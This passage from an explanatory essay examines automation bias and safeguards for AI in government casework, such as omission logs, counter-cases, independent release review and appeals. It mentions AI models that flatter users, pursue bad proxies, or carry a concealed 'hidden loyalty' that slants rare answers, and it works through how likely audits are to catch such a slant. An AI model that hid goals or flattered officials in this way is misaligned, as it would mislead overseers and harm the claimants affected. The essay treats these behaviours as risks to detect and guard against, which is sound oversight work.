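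Human review can also shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who use it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have investigated further, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

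Green's evidence comes largely from risk scores, which are harder to check than AI summaries because a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, while an official can compare a summary with the file. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, reports that a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". According to the interviewee, the person assessed might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker hadn't read the summary. She may have noticed the problem because she knew the case, which an official given a stranger's eighty-page file would not.

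### Can training or better design improve review?

One promising method is to make people decide before they see the advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would break their release terms, by missing court or committing another crime. They scored each estimate as

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

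where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise.

| Advice | Average score | Share of advice that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | – |
| After every first estimate | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Only when a second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | – |

Advice improved the estimates even when participants ignored most of it. Selective advice did slightly better overall, but with it participants missed more of the defendants who went on to break their terms (51%, compared with 42% when they always saw the advice) and wrongly flagged fewer of the others (23%, compared with 38%).

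These gains are less impressive than they look. About 30% of defendants in the full dataset broke their terms, so if the test cases were similar, someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have scored about 0.79. Selective advice could also make capture easier, because the second model controls when an official sees advice, and people accept selective advice more than twice as often.

The experiment did not compare deciding first with seeing the advice immediately. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to a judgement first. It concludes that in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such methods failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a task much closer to official casework than those in most experiments. They failed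 most markedly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

Explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. In five studies with 731 participants, also reviewed in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A benefits summary that gives the page number for each statement could make checking that easy, but a fluent paragraph on why the claimant seems ineligible probably wouldn't. Neither would alert the official to a letter that had been left out.

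Training helps somewhat, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Paying people for accuracy helped in an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Participants without a financial stake declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the 1% to 7% and made participants more likely to override the advice and answer correctly. An office could similarly reward officials for accuracy on audited cases instead of for speed or agreement with the system.

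Trials that test training or extra review time with government officials are hard to find. Giving every draft extra time would also take many more staff hours. A caseworker who approves 40 drafts in a day of seven and a half hours has about 11 minutes for each. If reading a whole file takes 40 minutes, the caseworker could read four randomly chosen files in full and still have eight minutes for each of the others. Across 50 caseworkers, that is 200 full readings a day. If those readings catch every error, they would find about four errors a day at an error rate of 2%, and about 20 at a rate of 10%. The office would notice such a rise within days, a warning it would not get if officials had stopped checking.

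### Measuring how often officials yield

An office can measure how much officials defer to an AI system by having them judge the same cases before and after they see the system's output. Researchers call this the Judge-Advisor System, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used it to study advice from several AI models.

Suppose officials judge 1,000 cases alone and match the system in 800. After seeing its output, they match it in 950. If nobody abandoned an answer that the system agreed with, they have yielded in 150 of 200 disagreements:

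(950 − 800) / (1,000 − 800) = 75%

This could still be sensible, because the system may have been right in most of those 150 cases. The office therefore inserts 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong. If officials accept 40 of them, they can't be agreeing because the advice is good. A sample of 50 is small, but the true acceptance rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%.

The officials may have made some of the 40 mistakes anyway. If they would have got ten of the 50 wrong unaided, and those ten are among the 40 mistakes, the false recommendations overturned 30 of the 40 judgements they would otherwise have got right, which is again 75%.

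That shows the office depends on the system, but capture also requires that the office fail to correct wrong decisions. The office could test this by putting the 40 wrong decisions through its usual quality checks and a mock appeal. If these catch 35 within a month, the office relies heavily on the system but can still correct its mistakes. If they catch none, the office has good reason to think the system has captured its decisions in that area.

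The test could underestimate everyday deference, because deciding before they see the output may make officials more resistant to it. A second, randomly chosen group that sees the output immediately would show whether it does. Officials may also become suspicious if one recommendation in 20 is wrong when they are used to one in 200. The test is also slow, since 1,000 unaided judgements at half an hour each would take 500 hours.

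Planting mistaken recommendations in live cases would give more realistic results than using closed ones, because officials may take more care in an exercise. But a planted recommendation to refuse a claim could leave the claimant without money. The office could hold back every test decision until a second official, working from the correct recommendation, had confirmed the outcome. That would still delay the claim, and a fault in the procedure could let a wrongful refusal take effect. Planting only mistaken recommendations to award claims would reduce the danger to claimants but would not measure how readily officials refuse people wrongly.

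Closed files therefore seem the better place to start, and for decisions about detention or the use of force they may be the only defensible choice. If an office uses live cases, someone outside it should approve the test design, and staff should know in advance that tests take place. Airports run similar tests by adding fake images of weapons to baggage X-rays. The screener learns of the test within moments, and no passenger loses anything. A benefits office would find it hard to meet those conditions.

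### Which safeguard interrupts which mechanism?

Measurement tells an office that it has a problem, but the remedy depends on how the office is losing control.

| How control is lost | Possible safeguard | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| The system leaves out evidence | Logs of what it showed and omitted | Proposed designs |
| Approval is easier than checking | Delays, written reasons and counter-arguments | Mixed results from experiments on similar methods |
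| The system pursues a bad proxy | An independent team that can block its release | US rules require a weaker form of independent review |
| Many offices share one model's errors | Comparison across models | Small research tests |
| Staff can't work without the system | Regular exercises without it | US agencies had to manage without Claude in 2026 |
| Leaving the supplier costs too much | Portable data and several suppliers | A US government platform offers several companies' models |
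| A model has a hidden loyalty | Independent audit | A laboratory exercise with one model |
| Officials delegate too much | Limits on what the system may do | Canada's directive and local bans on police facial recognition |
| Nobody can challenge the outcome | Appeals | Long use, but individual appeals seldom changed the rule |

### Finding what the system left out

The first of Niu's four proposed countermeasures is an audit of omitted evidence. The system would attach to each important output a record that lists separately the material the model received, the passages the system retrieved but excluded, and those it cut for length. Each exclusion would have a short reason code, such as "redundant" or "too old".

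In the benefits file with 160 passages, this could mean a list of 150 excluded passages, which no caseworker would read. Such lists are more useful to an auditor with thousands of files. Suppose neighbours' notes appear in 400 files but reach the model in only 20, while doctors' letters nearly always reach it. The auditor could add the missing notes, rerun the drafts and count how many refusals become awards.

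Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose broader decision records that include the model's version, its instructions, the tools it used and its uncertainty, in a form that auditors could search across cases. Such records would help investigators reconstruct a decision, but they would also create a large store of sensitive personal information. They would show what information the model received, but not how much each item influenced its output.

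### Making approval less automatic

Niu's second countermeasure adds delays to high-stakes approvals. An official would have to request more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason before signing. Two extra minutes on each of 2,000 daily decisions would add about 67 hours of work a day, which is a full day's work for about nine people. Officials could learn to paste in a stock reason, so an office would need to check whether the delay changed any decisions. Niu accepts that such safeguards slow the work down, and expects that organisations under pressure to work quickly will adopt them only if purchasing rules or regulations require it.

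The requirement should apply equally to accepting and rejecting a recommendation. Green notes that some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and recommends evaluating these rules. The rules might prevent careless overrides, but they also make agreement the easier choice.

Niu would also require a counter-case, an argument against the system's first output, followed by a recorded decision between the two. This could expose a one-sided summary or an answer that flattered the official. But if the same model writes both arguments from the same ten passages, neither will mention the neighbour's note. A fresh search of the file or a second model would make the counter-case more independent. Two equally fluent arguments can also make a clear case look evenly matched.

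Helming and Marsh apply similar ideas to policy advice in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines that AlgorithmWatch published in 2026. They ask an organisation to name one person who is responsible for a chatbot's use and another who checks it. The first person challenges the chatbot's answers and keeps a short record of what it contributed and what they accepted or rejected. The second must send the work back if the record shows no real challenge.

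In an invented example, a transport official has to brief a minister on traffic congestion. Before opening the chatbot, the official lists the groups affected and their interests, and sends the list to a manager. The chatbot first recommends charging drivers, but switches to public transport when the question mentions people on low incomes. The official tries other perspectives, asks for criticism of the shortlist and sends key factual claims to analysts. The manager still thinks the chatbot may have influenced the first shortlist too much.

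The list made without AI is the most useful part, because it gives the manager something to compare the final brief with. The guidelines also recommend swap tests, in which the official changes the stated audience or the source of an argument and sees whether the answer changes. These tests take minutes and could catch the kind of sycophancy AlgorithmWatch found in its experiments. But the guidelines come with no trial results, and they depend on people reporting their own chatbot use, so the manager would have nothing to check if a minister consulted a chatbot privately.

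### Checking the model and its updates

To deal with bad proxies, Niu wants a safety team that can block a system's release and does not answer to the people who build it or improve its scores. In the benefits office, the builders might report that fewer claimants were appealing, and the team would check whether decisions had improved or claimants had given up. Niu would judge the team's independence partly by its record of delaying or blocking releases. If a team never blocks a release, it may be powerless, or the systems may be good. Submitting a version with a known fault would help show which explanation is right.

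Systems also change after release. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the system enough to amend, in effect, the rule it applied, the agency would have to start a new legal process. Agencies would need to compare old and new versions case by case, because totals can stay the same while individual decisions change. If both versions refused 600 of the same 2,000 claims, the update could still have turned 100 refusals into awards and 100 awards into refusals.

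Comparing models from different developers can reveal errors that one model makes consistently. Suppose two models each make the wrong yes-or-no decision in 50 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, they will share only two or three, and comparing their decisions will reveal about 47 of the first model's 50 errors. If similar training makes them share 30, the comparison will reveal only 20. Officials also have to resolve the disagreements, and may be too confident when the models agree.

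Comparison might not reveal a hidden loyalty that affects only one subject. If a model slants its answer to one question in 10,000, an auditor who asks 1,000 random questions has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of asking one that triggers the slant. The auditor can improve those odds by concentrating on subjects where someone would gain from a slant, such as the supplier's own contracts. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the one team that failed to find the model's concealed goal was limited to querying it. Governments could therefore require suppliers to give independent auditors secure access to the weights and training data. Suppliers may resist in order to protect trade secrets, and an audit that found nothing would still not prove that the model had no hidden loyalty.

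### Keeping the ability to leave

An audit is of little use if the office can't act on it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend contracts that let agencies take their data with them, require suppliers to disclose how they update their models and allow an agency to change models without rebuilding its tools. In the earlier example, an agency faced a bill of $360,000 because each of its 60 tools took 80 hours to move. If a common interface cut that to ten hours, the cost would fall to

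60 × 10 × 75 = $45,000

The agency would still have to pay to build and test the interface, and a second model may share the first one's faults. Changing suppliers also doesn't replace staff the agency has lost. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) asks teams what contingency plans they have for failures in a supplier's technology, and calls a clear response plan an important but often overlooked option. A plan to return to manual work is credible only if staff can still do that work.

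An office could learn how long a shutdown of the system would take to become a crisis by having staff decide claims without it on one working day in 20. In the office whose 50 caseworkers approve 2,000 drafts a day but can write only 400 decisions themselves, this would reduce output by 1,600 decisions a month, or 4%. The unaided decisions would also provide a standard for checking the system. One day a month may not be enough to preserve a caseworker's skill, so the office should track the quality of those decisions.

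### Limits, stop powers and appeals

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose fixed safety levels for government AI, with the required safeguards depending on the AI's powers. If a court's AI moved from drafting research memos to recommending bail, the court would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a person sign each decision and provide an appeal. Uses with greater effects would need an outside audit or advance approval. The levels could prevent a drafting tool from gradually taking on more important work without review. But somebody has to notice that the tool's role has changed for the new safeguards to apply, and officials may not report that they now follow its memos.

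Technical permissions can enforce some limits more dependably than instructions can. An agent without access to the payment system can't enter a refusal there, whatever its instructions. Restricting access prevents unauthorised action but not influence, because an official may still copy the agent's draft into the system without reading it.

Someone also needs the power to stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes what applicants say and evaluates their suitability, but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person assessing an applicant can ignore the evaluation, while separate teams that monitor the whole system and its fairness can switch the evaluation off. This division makes sense because an assessor who sees one garbled transcript can't tell that it is part of a pattern.

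Appeals bring in evidence from outside the office and don't require access to the model. As Robodebt showed, they work poorly as the only safeguard. They would be more useful if the office had to look for similar cases whenever an appeal revealed a fault in the system. If one claimant won because the software had misread a handwritten medical record, the office would search for other refusals that involved handwriting. This search depends on good decision records, and the appeal body must not rely on the same summary the official used.

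### Should some decisions exclude AI?

Green would reverse the usual order by requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review of the justification and approval. It could not use an algorithm that violated rights or suited the decision badly, even with an official in charge. Several US jurisdictions have already banned police use of facial recognition.

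One public servant interviewed for *Fault Lines* did not think AI should currently be used for any decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, want to restrict a different use, in which language models simulate a population so that policymakers can see how people might react. A simulation of immigrants could help a government to design better services or more effective deportations. It is also hard to validate, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the government did not choose. Luo and colleagues would give simulations of marginalised groups no significant role unless those groups had helped to design and check them.

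The British toolkit allows teams to avoid a risk entirely when the possible harm and the cost of reducing it are both too high. But its scoring method may hide such cases. Teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) unless the team adds a weighting.

Keeping AI out also has drawbacks. The toolkit warns that fear of unknown risks can prevent public bodies from adopting useful technology. Suppose AI drafts cut the wait for a disability decision from six months to two, but cause 200 wrongful refusals among 10,000 claimants. Most claimants would benefit, but the 200 would be much worse off. A ban would protect those 200 by making everyone wait four months longer, which would cause some claimants serious hardship.

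Caputo makes a broader case for adoption. US agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to follow their work. The usual remedy has been more procedure, which adds its own complexity. The government spent three years revising one limit on fine-particle air pollution, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction to the rule. Caputo argues that recent attempts to make government simpler and easier to control are reducing its ability to deal with dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI.

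AI could make that trade-off less severe by helping outsiders search a huge record, translate technical passages and find the assumptions behind a decision. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools to a set standard. Giving outsiders this help is a good answer to the claim that AI necessarily makes government more opaque, and a legislator's office with six staff would gain more from it than a ministry with thousands. But the benefit depends on the overseers' independence. A court that used the agency's own model to examine its reasoning could miss the same omission. An audit standard that an agency helped write might also reward it for testing only what its system did well.

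Caputo also points out that US agencies are adopting AI while they lose expert staff. That combination is more dangerous than adoption alone, because the departing experts could have noticed the system's mistakes or taken over its work. A government that wants faster decisions from AI could keep those staff until it has measured how well the office detects the system's errors and works without it.

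A government could also let an AI system award benefits but never refuse them. People with straightforward claims would get their money quickly, and officials would have more time for everyone else. But officials would know that the system had not approved the claims that reached them, and they might start to treat that as a recommendation to refuse. Sending them a random, unmarked share of the claims the system would have approved would weaken that signal. It would also show how often officials refused people who had a good case.
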